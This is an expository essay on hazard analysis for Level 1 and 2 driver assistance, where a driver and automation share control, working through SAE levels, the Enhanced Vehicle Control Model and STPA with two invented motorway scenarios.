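# Hazard analysis when a human and an AI share control, with driver assistance as the main case

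## Driver assistance as shared control, and the terms of hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could harm people, so that its designers can remove or contain those hazards. The chemical industry developed one of its best-known methods, and carmakers adopted it as vehicles came to use more electronics. Driver assistance is awkward to analyze this way because software and a person control the same car. The software steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and steps in when the software errs. A crash can result from either of them or from how they interact.

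### The driving task and the SAE levels

The common vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021). It defines the "dynamic driving task" as everything a driver does in real time to move a car through traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. Choosing a destination or a route is not part of the task. The taxonomy divides the task between human and machine at six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), of which levels 1 to 3 matter most here.

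| Level | The automation, while engaged | The human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving, supervises the automation, decides when to switch it on or off, takes over at once whenever necessary |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Has the same duties as at Level 1, including the watching and responding that the automation cannot complete |
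| 3 | Performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it) | Need not supervise, but must respond to a request to intervene or to an evident vehicle failure |

The human duties at Levels 1 and 2 are worded almost identically, but Level 2 involves less physical work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives one rule for both: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." The person may not look away until Level 3, where the automation must keep driving for at least several seconds after it signals for help.

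SAE International uses "driver assistance" for Level 1 only and "driver support" for Levels 1 and 2 together. Here, "driver assistance" means both levels.

### Design intent and safety

According to SAE International, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do, and no set of tests could verify that level. The human's "role" is likewise the one the design expects, so a driver who ignores the road under adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over. The level numbers do not rank features by merit, and the SAE document imposes no requirements.

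Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, objected that the levels mostly reflect an engineer's view of the car and neglect the driver's. *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (Koopman, 2021) argues that a car that meets only the Level 2 definition is unlikely to be safe, because the definition relies on the driver to supervise the automation, and people do this badly and get worse at it as the automation improves. Koopman would add "effective" driver monitoring, meaning sensors that check whether the driver is supervising and keep the driver doing so. J3016 describes such monitoring as useful but leaves it optional. Koopman conceded in 2021 that nobody yet knew whether eye tracking would work well enough at scale. At Level 3, the concern shifts to how much warning the driver gets, which is a few seconds when the automation fails and possibly none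 when something breaks in the vehicle itself.

*Unsafe At Any Level*, a viewpoint in Communications of the ACM by researchers who study automation in aviation and military operations, goes further and treats the levels of automation themselves as part of the cause of crashes. It opens with the case of Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla said the crash could only have happened if he was not paying attention. The researchers accuse engineers of "leftover allocation," which means automating whatever the technology permits and leaving the rest to the driver, without asking whether the remaining tasks form a job that a person can do.

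This criticism is partly wrong. J3016 sets out the driver's duties at each level, so the levels do not concern only the machine, and SAE International disclaims any verdict on safety. (The 2018 edition, as the viewpoint quotes it, had the driver intervene to maintain "safe operation" of the vehicle; the 2021 edition has only "operation".) But the main criticism holds, because J3016 does not require a manufacturer to show that a person can perform those duties for an hour on an empty motorway. An analyst can learn from the level who is supposed to catch an error, but still has to find out whether that person will do so.

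### Shared and traded control

SAE International avoids the word "control" when describing who does what, because lawyers, engineers and the public mean different things by it. SAE asks anyone who does use the word to describe the control system they have in mind.

Researchers use "shared control" both broadly and narrowly. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) applies the term to systems in which a human and a machine both contribute to a task, particularly at intermediate levels of automation. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) considers a narrower arrangement, haptic shared control, in which the driver continuously corrects the automation through the steering. It compares this with traded control, in which the driver intervenes only when necessary.

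The broad sense of shared control suits hazard analysis better. In this sense, control is shared whenever the human and the automation both influence the vehicle, at the same moment or at different levels of the task. Control is traded when they take turns, with a transfer in between. A Level 2 motorway assistant involves both sharing and trading. The automation makes split-second corrections to steering and speed, while the driver chooses lanes and exits and decides whether to keep the assistant on. When the driver takes the wheel, control of the steering transfers to them. This is a takeover, whether or not the system issued a request.

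### Losses, hazards and their causes

A loss is the harm that everyone wants to avoid, such as a rear-end collision that injures a passenger. Leveson and Thomas (2018) define losses broadly in the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Their examples, which the open-source foundation Eclipse reproduces, include death, property damage, a failed mission and unhappy customers. They also warn against naming a component in a loss, because "the camera fails" is at most a cause of a loss.

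Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a state of the system that, together with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment, will lead to a loss. A car that follows another too closely for its speed is in such a state. Usually nothing happens, but the cars can collide if the one in front brakes hard on a wet road. The definition limits hazards to states that engineers can influence, so driving towards a stopped lorry without slowing down is a hazard, but the lorry itself is not.

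Analysts usually classify the causes of hazards by whether they involve a malfunction, which is a departure from specified behaviour caused by a fault in hardware or software. In an example from SAE International, a camera fails and the lane-keeping feature can no longer detect the lane markings. The feature shows a message and switches itself off, and the driver must steer immediately.

A functional insufficiency is a limit of specification or performance that can cause a hazard without any fault. For example, a working camera running the software its maker released may not recognise an overturned lorry because the training images contained hardly any lorries on their sides. The overturned lorry is the triggering condition, the circumstance on the road that turns the limit into dangerous behaviour. SAE International excludes momentary lapses of this sort at Levels 1 and 2 from its definition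 of a system failure, so a Level 2 car that drives into a lorry it cannot recognise has not had a system failure under that definition. Carmakers accordingly work under separate standards, ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448 for insufficiencies, and ISO 21448 excludes whatever ISO 26262 already covers (ISO, 2022).

Misuse is use that the maker did not intend, such as a driver answering messages because the car has held its lane without trouble for an hour. ISO 21448 covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. It excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which are called feature abuse, according to GlobalSpec's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) describes what seems to be a clear case, in which a Peugeot 508 left the motorway and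 ran into the verge while its driver sat in the back, boasting that a water bottle was driving the car. The bottle imitated the pull of a hand on the steering wheel. Foreseeable misuse and abuse can overlap, because a deliberate trick like this becomes foreseeable once it has spread. An analyst who then classes it as abuse in effect excuses the designer from preventing it.

### Before the event and after it

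According to Leveson (2013), in *What is STPA?*, all hazard analysis aims to identify the scenarios that lead to hazards, and so to losses, in order to eliminate or control them. The analyst works before any accident has happened, with a great many possible scenarios to consider and no wreckage to examine. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, report that in the car industry this has typically been desk work: a systematic review of what happens if each function fails, "energetic discussions" about what the driver would probably do, and large spreadsheets of assumptions.

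Accident analysis starts from a crash and works back to its causes. It has better evidence than hazard analysis, such as vehicle logs and witnesses, but only for the one sequence of events that occurred. Hindsight also makes a missed glance look like the whole explanation. The findings should inform the next hazard analysis.

Both activities rest on an accident model, a theory of how accidents come about, which determines what the analyst looks for. After the Mountain View crash, for example, Tesla looked for a broken promise to the driver and found none, while researchers writing in Communications of the ACM looked for and found a foreseeable link between the design and the crash.

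### The driver as safeguard and as source of error

Car safety engineering has long relied on the driver to help keep the vehicle under control when something fails. Monkhouse and colleagues trace this reliance to the Vienna Convention, a road-traffic treaty that requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. If an engine controller fails, a driver who is already steering and watching the road can often cope. Engineers treat this as reducing the risk and call it controllability, the estimated ability of the people at risk to avoid harm once a hazardous event begins.

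Driver assistance relies on drivers to catch the automation's mistakes while relieving them of the activity that kept them alert and informed. Drivers may grow complacent or be wrong about which functions are active. Molloy and McDermid point out that even trained drivers may not know whether or why a sensor or a neural network is performing badly, and that a software update can change the car's behaviour overnight. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that training requirements are limited and roles are unclearly defined, even though drivers are legally and morally expected to be constantly vigilant.

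So the driver is both a safeguard against the automation's errors and a source of errors that the automation alters. The analyst therefore cannot assume that drivers will always catch the same share of the automation's misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the automation misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000 and drivers fail to catch 2% of those misses. That makes 2 collisions per 100,000 encounters. If the automation improves to one miss in 10,000 and drivers stay equally vigilant, the rate falls to 0.2. But if drivers who hardly ever see a miss now fail to catch 20% of them, the rate is still 2 per 100,000. Neither Koopman nor the ACM viewpoint measures how steeply vigilance falls.

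Two traditions are relevant to hazard analysis under shared control. Human-centred accident models explain a crash through what people perceived, believed and decided, and through the equipment, rules and organisations around them. AI-oriented failure taxonomies classify the failures of machine-learning software, such as missing an object, detecting one that isn't there, or giving a confident answer about a scene unlike anything in the training data.

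It is unsettled how well the older models apply to AI. Leveson's accident model STAMP, the basis of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, covers people, software and organisations. According to *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024), accidents in STAMP result from inadequate control over the system's behaviour and can happen without any component failing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists as an open question whether STAMP is also useful for AI systems, whose makers often specify them by example instead of by written procedure.

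### A hands-off motorway assistant

The argument from here on uses one imaginary car as its example. The car has a Level 2 assistant for motorways that combines lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, with adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed or a gap to the vehicle ahead. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. A camera monitors the driver's gaze and triggers a warning if the driver looks away for too long. The driver is still responsible for changing lanes. In both of the following events, the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h.

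In **event (a)**, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped vehicle, which the automation does not recognise, although nothing is broken. Molloy and McDermid describe this type of error as a false negative: the software mistakes an obstructed part of the scene for drivable road. No alarm sounds, because the automation has not detected the obstacle. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) calls such cases silent failures and considers them at least as critical for safety as the failures that do produce a takeover request. Suppose the stopped vehicle comes into view 90 metres away, which the car would cover in 3 seconds without braking. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, takes about 56 metres. That leaves the driver 34 metres, or 1.1 seconds, to see the vehicle, realise that the car is not going to stop, and get a foot onto the brake.

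In **event (b)**, lane centring drops out in a bend, with no sound or message that the driver notices, while adaptive cruise control keeps holding the speed. The cause could be a camera fault, which would make the event a malfunction, or worn lane markings that the software cannot follow, which would make it a functional insufficiency. If the bend has a radius of 1,000 metres and the steering returns to straight ahead, a car with 0.9 metres to spare on either side reaches the lane line in about 1.4 seconds. The driver-facing camera is of little use in that time. It can establish that the driver's eyes are on the road, but a driver who is looking at the bend may still believe that the car is steering.

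## Mapping who controls what

Before looking for hazards, an analyst needs a model of which driving tasks the person performs, which the software performs, and what information each can get about the other. For decades the car industry could skip most of this work because the driver did all the driving.

### The MISRA model

The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) drew driving as a control loop. The driver operates the controls, the vehicle's systems respond, the car moves, and the driver observes the movement and corrects it. *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) illustrates the loop with the accelerator pedal. The driver presses harder if the car gains speed too slowly, and lets go and then brakes if it gains speed too quickly.

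Monkhouse finds three assumptions behind this picture: the driver is always in control, the driver is always aware of the surroundings, and a system that fails can safely switch itself off. These assumptions worked well for engine electronics. Engineers could require, for instance, that no fault make the car exceed the acceleration the driver asked for by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than a second, and trust the driver to cope with any fault within that limit.

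All three fail once software does part of the driver's work. With adaptive cruise control on, the driver is not demanding any particular acceleration, so a limit relative to "driver demand" has nothing to refer to. The driver also has a new job, monitoring the automation, which depends on feedback from the vehicle's systems, but the MISRA diagram has no line for that feedback. Switching off is not reliably safe either. In event (b), lane centring creates the hazard by switching off in a bend.

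### Michon's three levels

Monkhouse and colleagues first tried to repair the model by splitting its "driver control" box into a human half and a machine half. This mostly added clutter, although it did bring out how differently a person and a set of sensors perceive the same road. They turned instead to a hierarchy of driving tasks that Michon published in 1985:

- **Strategy** covers the choice of route and the general plan for the journey. These decisions play out over a long period and need no split-second response.
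- **Manoeuvring** covers tasks that last a few seconds and mostly follow rules, such as overtaking or negotiating a junction.
- **Control** covers steering, braking and accelerating, which an experienced driver does in fractions of a second and largely without thinking.

The levels matter because automation takes over more at some than at others. The motorway assistant does nearly all the work at the control level, some at the manoeuvring level and none at the strategy level. SAE International's "dynamic driving task" leaves out strategy, including the decision whether to use the assistant in fog.

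### The Enhanced Vehicle Control Model

The Enhanced Vehicle Control Model replaces MISRA's single box with Michon's three levels. The strategy level takes in the driver's goals, such as getting to work, and passes down route criteria, including how urgent the trip is. The manoeuvring level selects a manoeuvre and sends the control level a sequence of actions with criteria for carrying them out, such as steering gently because the road may be icy. The control level sends commands to the "smart actuators" that steer, brake and propel the car. Information also flows upwards, for example when slow traffic changes the expected arrival time.

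A second group of elements describes the car as a physical object. The actuators produce "vehicle system behaviour", such as torque at the driven wheels. This acts through the tyre contact patch, where the tyre touches the road, and results in "complete vehicle behaviour", the motion of the whole car. The current manoeuvre and the physical environment affect how the first leads to the second, so a car that enters a bend too fast may run wide despite a correct steering command. The traffic environment contains the other road users.

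Sensing closes the loop by feeding data into a block called "models / perception", which holds each agent's picture of the road and of how the car is behaving on it. (An "agent" is the human or software performing a task.) A person has sight and a sense of balance, while the automation has cameras, radar and sometimes lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A comparator, labelled "error" in the diagram, checks the picture against new data. Small differences just update the picture, but a large difference goes to all three levels and can change what the agent decides. For a human, it can also bring a habitual task back to conscious attention. Monkhouse and colleagues suggest that the threshold between small and large differences matters for safety, because a driver may take over too early or keep using the automation in conditions it cannot handle.

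In event (a), the automation's software does not recognise the stopped vehicle, so its picture is of a clear lane and its comparator finds no error. The driver sees the vehicle but may expect the car to brake for it. The driver's comparator then finds an error only when the car fails to brake, which uses up some of the little time available. In event (b), the driver's picture is of a car that is steering itself, and nothing may contradict that picture until the car begins to drift. The published model has one comparator, which stands for the human, the automation or both. The motorway assistant is better drawn with two, because the dangerous cases are those in which the driver's and the automation's pictures differ and neither detects the difference.

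### Three features on the model

Monkhouse and colleagues tried the model on three features, using an existing list of driving tasks. For each task they asked which agent does it, which monitors it, and which is responsible for safety.

Adaptive cruise control performs the task of following another vehicle but cannot fully monitor that task. When a car cuts in from the next lane, a driver usually notices the visual cues before the automation reacts, and the automation may not have the authority to brake hard enough. Adding lane centring showed that the list of driving tasks, which dates from manual driving, was missing one. The researchers called it "use automation appropriately" and placed it at the strategy level. It requires the driver to know, for example, that packed snow can block the radar.

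The third feature, traffic jam assist, affected only 8 of the 26 task groups, but that was enough to let drivers drop out of the control loop. It exposed a second missing task, "monitor automation". The researchers class this feature as Level 3 but also expect the driver to stay vigilant, which is a Level 2 duty under SAE International's definitions, so even specialists can find the division of labour hard to state consistently.

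The evaluation was done on paper, without drivers or crash data. It showed that the model can describe such features and prompt useful questions, but not that it finds hazards other models miss. Monkhouse and colleagues acknowledged that the model did not represent time, so they expected some causes of hazards to stay undiscovered. They also acknowledged that it came without a method for using it. Monkhouse later supplied one, based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis.

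### Ways of sharing control

In the analyst's diagram, a line from "driver" to "steering" can stand for several arrangements. Monkhouse takes the main distinctions from a review by Abbink and colleagues. The last column of the table below shows what each distinction implies for the diagram.

| Arrangement | How it works | Example | What the analyst must draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haptic shared control | Driver and automation apply force to the same steering wheel | Lane-keeping assistance | Both forces, the limit on the automation's force, and what the driver feels |
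| Input-mixing shared control | Software combines the driver's command with the automation's | Steer-by-wire | The rule for combining them, and how the driver learns what the car actually did |
| Traded control | Driver and automation take turns | Switching cruise control on, overriding it or cancelling it | Every transfer, its trigger, how each agent learns of it, and how long it takes |
| Supervisory control | A person sets a goal and the machine pursues it unattended | Some industrial processes | The goal, the information that comes back, and the means of intervening |

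Abbink and colleagues hold that true sharing happens at the control level and that agents tend to trade the tasks above it. Monkhouse found sharing mostly at the manoeuvring level. Much of this disagreement is about the definition of sharing, since she counts traded tasks as shared.

The motorway assistant changes between control arrangements during a single trip. While the driver holds the wheel, lane centring is haptic, meaning the driver can feel the automation steering and feel it stop. Once the driver lets go, that feedback is lost, and in event (b) it was probably the quickest warning available. Simulator studies can compare how drivers perform under haptic and traded control, but the analyst must first notice that a hands-off feature switches between the two. Supervisory control is the wrong label for the hands-off state at Level 2, because the driver may not leave the machine unattended.

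### A responsibility table for the motorway assistant

Monkhouse turned the list of driving tasks into a set of "behavioural competencies" and filled in a responsibility table for a Level 2 highway assistant that requires the driver to keep light hand pressure on the wheel. The table below adapts this approach to the hands-off car.

| Competency | Does it | Monitors it | What the row exposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
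| Use automation appropriately | Driver | Nobody | Gap: the driver may not know that worn lane markings can defeat lane centring |
| Watch the surroundings | Driver | Automation, by camera | Gap: the camera checks where the eyes point, not what the driver has understood |
| Maintain speed | Automation | Automation | Gap: the driver must still notice a temporary speed limit |
| Follow other vehicles | Automation | Both | Double assignment: the two may detect a car cutting in at different moments |
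| Keep position in lane | Automation | Both | Gap in event (b): nobody steers until the driver notices |
| Avoid obstacles | Both | Both | Double assignment in event (a): the driver waits for braking that the automation has no reason to start |
| Change lane | Driver | Driver | Double assignment: lane centring pulls the car back until it cancels |
| Transfer control | Both | Nobody | Gap in event (b): steering passes to a driver who does not know it |

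The table has no column for safety because every entry at Level 2 would be "driver". Whether the driver is in fact responsible depends on what responsibility means. In their 2020 paper, Monkhouse and colleagues assigned responsibility for safety to the agent with the potential to spot a developing danger and act on it. In the thesis, Monkhouse uses "responsibility" only for a duty that comes with a role. The driver using the motorway assistant has that duty in all eight rows, but may not have the ability to spot the danger and act in the second or so that event (a) or (b) allows. An analyst should record both duty and ability, and treat any row where an agent has one without the other as a likely source of hazards. Recording only duties would repeat the "leftover allocation" that critics of the SAE levels complain about.

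Filling in the cells takes judgement, and careful people disagree. The main text of Monkhouse's thesis makes obstacle avoidance, the competency on which event (a) depends, predominantly the driver's job, whereas an appendix assigns it to the automation, with both agents monitoring. When engineers at Oxbotica, a developer of self-driving software, each completed a table for their own company's system, the tables differed. Monkhouse could not tell whether the method was unreliable or the engineers knew different things about the system. Either way, one person's table is weak evidence of who controls what. A design team that cannot agree on who avoids obstacles has probably not made it clear to drivers either, so it seems sensible to have several people fill in the table separately and then investigate the cells where they differ.

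### How the map goes wrong

A common mistake is to draw the boundary around a single component. Under ISO 26262 the analyst examines an "item", typically one vehicle feature, and looks for faults inside it. Event (a) involves no fault, so this kind of analysis would miss it. Monkhouse compared her work with a 2018 study of lane centring by Becker and colleagues for the US road safety agency, which covered only malfunctions. She was surprised that it did not list loss of vehicle stability as a hazard. Her own analysis included the case where driver and automation steer the same way at once and together exceed the tyres' grip. She cautions that the two studies had different scopes, and that her long experience in the industry may explain her findings better than the model does. A wide boundary also has a drawback, since the Enhanced Vehicle Control Model cannot readily show how the steering,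 brakes and differential coordinate, and an analyst still needs detailed diagrams for those parts.

Another mistake is to draw the driver as a single box at the top of the diagram, above the automation it commands. Monkhouse and Ward (2024) argue in *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* that this layout suits supervision, perhaps in an industrial plant, but not a car whose driver also shares the low-level work. The layout is accurate enough when the driver switches the assistant on. It is misleading when the driver swerves around debris while lane centring steers back towards the middle, because both are then doing the same task. Drawing the driver at all three of Michon's levels shows the conflict.

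Transfers of control are easy to leave out because lists of manual driving tasks do not contain any. Monkhouse added "transition of control" to her own list only after her case studies showed it was missing. The regulation for automated lane-keeping systems, which she also analysed, has 19 clauses on such transitions. For the motorway assistant, the map should include the driver switching the system on, the driver overriding it, and the system disengaging, both with and without a warning that the driver notices. It should also include partial transfers, such as event (b), in which the steering returns to the driver while the automation keeps control of the speed, so the car still feels as if it is driving itself.

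The last omission from the Enhanced Vehicle Control Model is the manufacturer, which influences both agents. Its software updates change what the automation does. Its product names, advertising and handbook shape what the driver expects, as does the driver's own experience of the feature. Monkhouse and colleagues found that Audi sold traffic jam assist on both its Q2 and Q7 models, but only the Q7, with its richer set of sensors, could follow a line of traffic around a stranded vehicle. Someone who learned the feature in a Q7 and then borrowed a Q2 would have good reason to expect the Q2 to do the same. An update could also leave drivers with wrong expectations of their own car. The analyst can add the manufacturer to the map, with one arrow to the automation and another to the driver's understanding of it, then check at each update whether any change to the automation comes with a matching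 change in what the manufacturer tells the driver.

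## Finding unsafe control actions by the driver and the automation

Once an analyst has mapped who controls what, they work out when each control action could lead to harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for doing this. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, names STPA and HAZOP, which came from the chemical industry, as the two techniques that engineers most often use on automated driving.

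### Safety as a control problem

Engineers were using methods such as failure modes and effects analysis by the 1940s, first on military equipment and later in the Apollo programme. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains that these methods treat an accident as a chain of events in which components fail or people make errors. This approach works less well for software, because a program can do exactly what its specification requires and still contribute to a crash.

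Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), dates from the early 2000s. In STAMP, safety depends on constraints, such as "keep enough distance to stop", and an accident happens when the people and machines in control fail to enforce them. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes this as treating safety as a problem of control rather than component reliability.

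A STAMP diagram contains controllers, the process they control, the actuators that carry out their commands, and the sensors that provide feedback. Each controller has a control algorithm, which determines what it does, and a process model, which represents the state of the process it controls. The driver's process model consists of beliefs about the car and the road, while the automation's consists of estimates, such as where the lane lines run and how far away the next vehicle is. Either model can be wrong, and a controller with a sound control algorithm can still act unsafely if its process model is wrong.

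The same diagram can include managers and regulators as controllers. Investigators also use STAMP after a crash, in a companion method called CAST.

### Steps 1 and 2: hazards and control structure

STPA has four steps. In the first, the analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the motorway assistant, the losses are death, injury and damage to property. Four hazards cover most of what could go wrong, and they are close to those that Monkhouse used for a similar feature:

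- **H1:** the car is too close to a vehicle or object ahead to stop in time.
- **H2:** the car leaves its lane when the driver does not intend it to.
- **H3:** the car slows so abruptly that the vehicle behind cannot avoid it.
- **H4:** the car loses stability.

Every later finding must trace back to one of these hazards, which keeps faults that could never hurt anyone out of the analysis. Each hazard can be rewritten as a constraint that prevents it. For H1, the constraint is "the car must always be able to stop before it reaches what is ahead".

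The second step is to draw the control structure. For this car, that is the map of driver, automation and vehicle from the previous section. Both controllers can steer and brake, and the driver can also switch the assistant on and off and set its speed. The automation sends messages to the driver, and the driver-facing camera sends data about the driver to the automation. These two links between the controllers are easy to forget because neither moves the car.

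### Step 3: four ways to be unsafe

The analyst now takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

1. The controller does not provide the action when safety requires it.
2. The controller provides the action when doing so creates a hazard.
3. The controller provides the action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops the action too soon or continues it for too long.

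According to Rismani and colleagues, a complete description of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. One example is "the automation (controller) does not provide (type) braking (action) when a stopped vehicle is in its lane (context), which leads to H1". The context is essential because the automation is right not to brake nearly all the time on a motorway, so "does not brake" alone does not identify an unsafe control action.

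The table below applies the four categories to steering and braking by both controllers. Codes starting with A refer to the automation, and codes starting with D refer to the driver.

| Action | Not provided | Provided | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation brakes | **A1:** does not brake for a stopped vehicle in its lane (H1) | **A2:** brakes hard for an object that isn't there, with a vehicle close behind (H3) | **A3:** starts braking when too little distance remains (H1) | **A4:** releases the brakes while the obstacle is still ahead (H1) |
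| Automation steers | **A5:** does not steer in a bend while nobody else is steering (H2) | **A6:** steers back to the lane centre while the driver steers around an obstacle (H1) | **A7:** resumes steering before the driver has finished a lane change (H2) | **A8:** stops steering partway through a bend, before the driver has taken over (H2) |
| Driver brakes | **D1:** does not brake for a stopped vehicle that the automation has missed (H1) | **D2:** brakes hard without need, with a vehicle close behind (H3) | **D3:** waits for the automation to brake, then brakes too late (H1) | **D4:** eases off in the belief that the automation is now braking (H1) |
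| Driver steers | **D5:** does not steer after lane centring has dropped out (H2) | **D6:** steers the same way as the automation, so that together they exceed the tyres' grip (H4) | **D7:** steers only once the car has drifted out of its lane (H2) | **D8:** stops steering around an obstacle on feeling the automation resist (H1) |

Event (a), the stopped vehicle that the automation does not recognise, combines A1 with D1 or D3. Event (b), the silent loss of lane centring in a bend, combines A8 with D5 or D7. A crash in either event requires unsafe control actions by both the driver and the automation, so an analyst who studied only one of them would find only one of the two actions.

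A fuller table would have rows for switching the assistant on and for the automation's messages to the driver. A driver who switches the assistant on in heavy fog provides a control action in an unsafe context, even if everything then works as designed.

### Step 4: a loss scenario for event (a)

The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The analyst looks for reasons a controller might choose the action, such as missing feedback or a wrong process model, and for reasons the car might not respond properly to a correct command, such as ice on the road.

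In event (a), the software receives sensor data about the stopped vehicle once the car ahead has moved aside, but mistakes that part of the scene for drivable road, so the automation's process model contains an empty lane. The control algorithm works correctly from that model and holds the speed, or may accelerate if the other car had been keeping it below the speed the driver set. The software also uses this model to decide whether to request a takeover, so it doesn't request one.

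The driver sees the stopped vehicle and knows that the assistant is on, but wrongly expects it to brake for whatever is in front. Each time the car slowed with the traffic ahead over the past hour, the driver had another reason to expect this. The driver-facing camera triggers no warning because it detects that the driver's eyes are on the road.

Suppose the driver waits one second for the assistant to start braking, then needs another second to get a foot on the pedal. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 60 of the 90 metres to a stopped vehicle in that time. Braking at 8 metres per second squared over the remaining 30 metres, it hits the vehicle at about 74 km/h. If the driver had not waited for the assistant, the car would have stopped with almost 4 metres to spare.

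This scenario leads to requirements that would not follow from the explanations "the camera missed it" and "the driver reacted late". For example, the assistant must not treat a lane as clear merely because the vehicle it was following has left it, and a driver looking at the road must be able to tell whether the assistant has detected an obstacle there.

### A loss scenario for event (b)

In event (b), the automation's process model is correct that the lane-centring software can no longer find the lane markings, and the software stops steering, as its specification requires. The feedback to the driver fails because strong sunlight washes out the dashboard symbol that shows the change. Monkhouse imagines a driver missing a request to take over for the same reason. The car's speed doesn't alert the driver either, because adaptive cruise control is still controlling it.

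The driver's process model was correct a moment ago but is now out of date. This is mode confusion, a false belief about which functions are active. With no hands on the wheel, the driver has to notice the drift, but the car moves only about 11 centimetres sideways in the first half-second. A driver who needs two seconds to see what is happening and grip the wheel starts to correct when the car is already 0.9 metres over the lane line. Monkhouse describes how an inattentive driver can then correct too fast and too far, making the car unstable.

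The camera fault and the worn lane markings both produce A8. Monkhouse adds another cause, in which the driver accidentally nudges the wheel and so cancels the feature. A single requirement could reduce the danger from all three. For example, the car could be required to hold its last steering angle for a moment unless the driver's hands are on the wheel.

### Extra questions about the person

Both scenarios depend on what the driver believed. Basic STPA allows for a wrong process model but gives the analyst little help in working out how a person might form one. Megan France's extension, *Engineering for Humans*, adds questions about this. As Monkhouse summarises it, the analyst asks whether the operator misunderstands the current state of the process, how the process behaves, or the environment. The analyst also asks how the operator updates those beliefs and whether the operator might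 choose the wrong action.

These distinctions separate the two test events, because the driver in event (a) is wrong about the assistant's behaviour and the driver in event (b) is wrong about its state. A clearer display of the current mode might prevent the crash in event (b), but it would not help in event (a), where the driver already knows the mode.

France's control diagram puts the human at the top, a layout that Monkhouse and Ward reject for cars, but Monkhouse keeps France's questions. She adds others, based on work by Hollnagel and Woods, about how long a person needs to evaluate an event and respond to it. For instance, a driver who has never received a takeover request may be startled by the first one and respond more slowly. Another driver may have to work out whether to brake or change lane.

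### Analysing the shared actions

Monkhouse's method also changes step 3. She selects only the control actions that the driver and the automation share, which for her Level 2 highway assistant are steering and changes of speed. She then examines each action together with every driving task that might require it. For example, the driver or the automation may steer to keep the car in its lane, to avoid obstacles or to leave a lane that is about to end.

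The main benefit comes from considering two tasks at once. In one of her scenarios, the driver begins to steer around an object, feels the automation pushing the other way, and stops. In another, the driver notices an object far ahead just as lane centring makes a routine correction, and mistakes the correction for the start of an avoidance manoeuvre. Neither controller has failed, and an analyst who considered each task separately could easily miss both scenarios.

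The scenarios also show that requirements can conflict. If a slight touch on the wheel cancels lane centring, drivers will sometimes cancel it by accident, as in event (b). If cancelling takes a firm turn, a driver trying to avoid an obstacle may not turn hard enough. Monkhouse writes requirements for the steering angle and steering rate that should cancel the feature, but leaves the values as unknowns. STPA can show that the threshold matters for safety, but finding a good value takes tests with drivers.

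Her tables have some weaknesses for this example. For steering, she treats "too late" as the same as "not provided". Doing this for the driver's braking in event (a) would erase the difference between D3 and D1, which is the difference between a collision at 74 km/h and one at 108 km/h. She also acknowledges that her lane-centring study concentrated on steering, and that examining the takeover request as a separate control action would have uncovered more problems with transfers. Event (b) is such a transfer, so an analyst of the hands-off car should give "hand steering to the driver" its own row.

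So far, the evidence for the method consists of case studies, most of which Monkhouse did herself. She calls the result a proof of concept and says practising engineers still need to try it in product development.

### FMEA, HAZOP and FRAM

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part of a system can fail and works out what each failure would do to the rest. In event (b), this would readily identify the camera fault. It would not cover the worn markings or any of event (a) unless the analyst broadened "failure" to include a working part that isn't good enough. Hawkins reports that FMEA, brainstorming and checklists, all of which ISO 26262 suggests, have not proved particularly effective for autonomous driving, mainly because there are so many road situations to consider.

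A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the system's intended functions. Analysts combine each function with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" and discuss the consequences of each deviation. Hawkins describes a version for automated vehicles, by Bagschik and colleagues, that has separate guidewords for perception, planning and action. Analysts who applied it to the function "select relevant object" would find the automation's half of event (a) without assuming a fault. They would find the driver's half only if they had also listed the driver's tasks as functions.

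Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from how work normally goes. The analyst describes the functions that people and machines perform, how each one varies from day to day, and how ordinary variations might combine into an accident. In event (a), the car ahead could change lanes a little late just as the driver glances at the mirror, and neither action would be an error. Monkhouse considered FRAM but decided against it because it doesn't require a model of the system, and she wanted a method to go with her model. Her reason is reasonable, but it doesn't show which method would find more problems.

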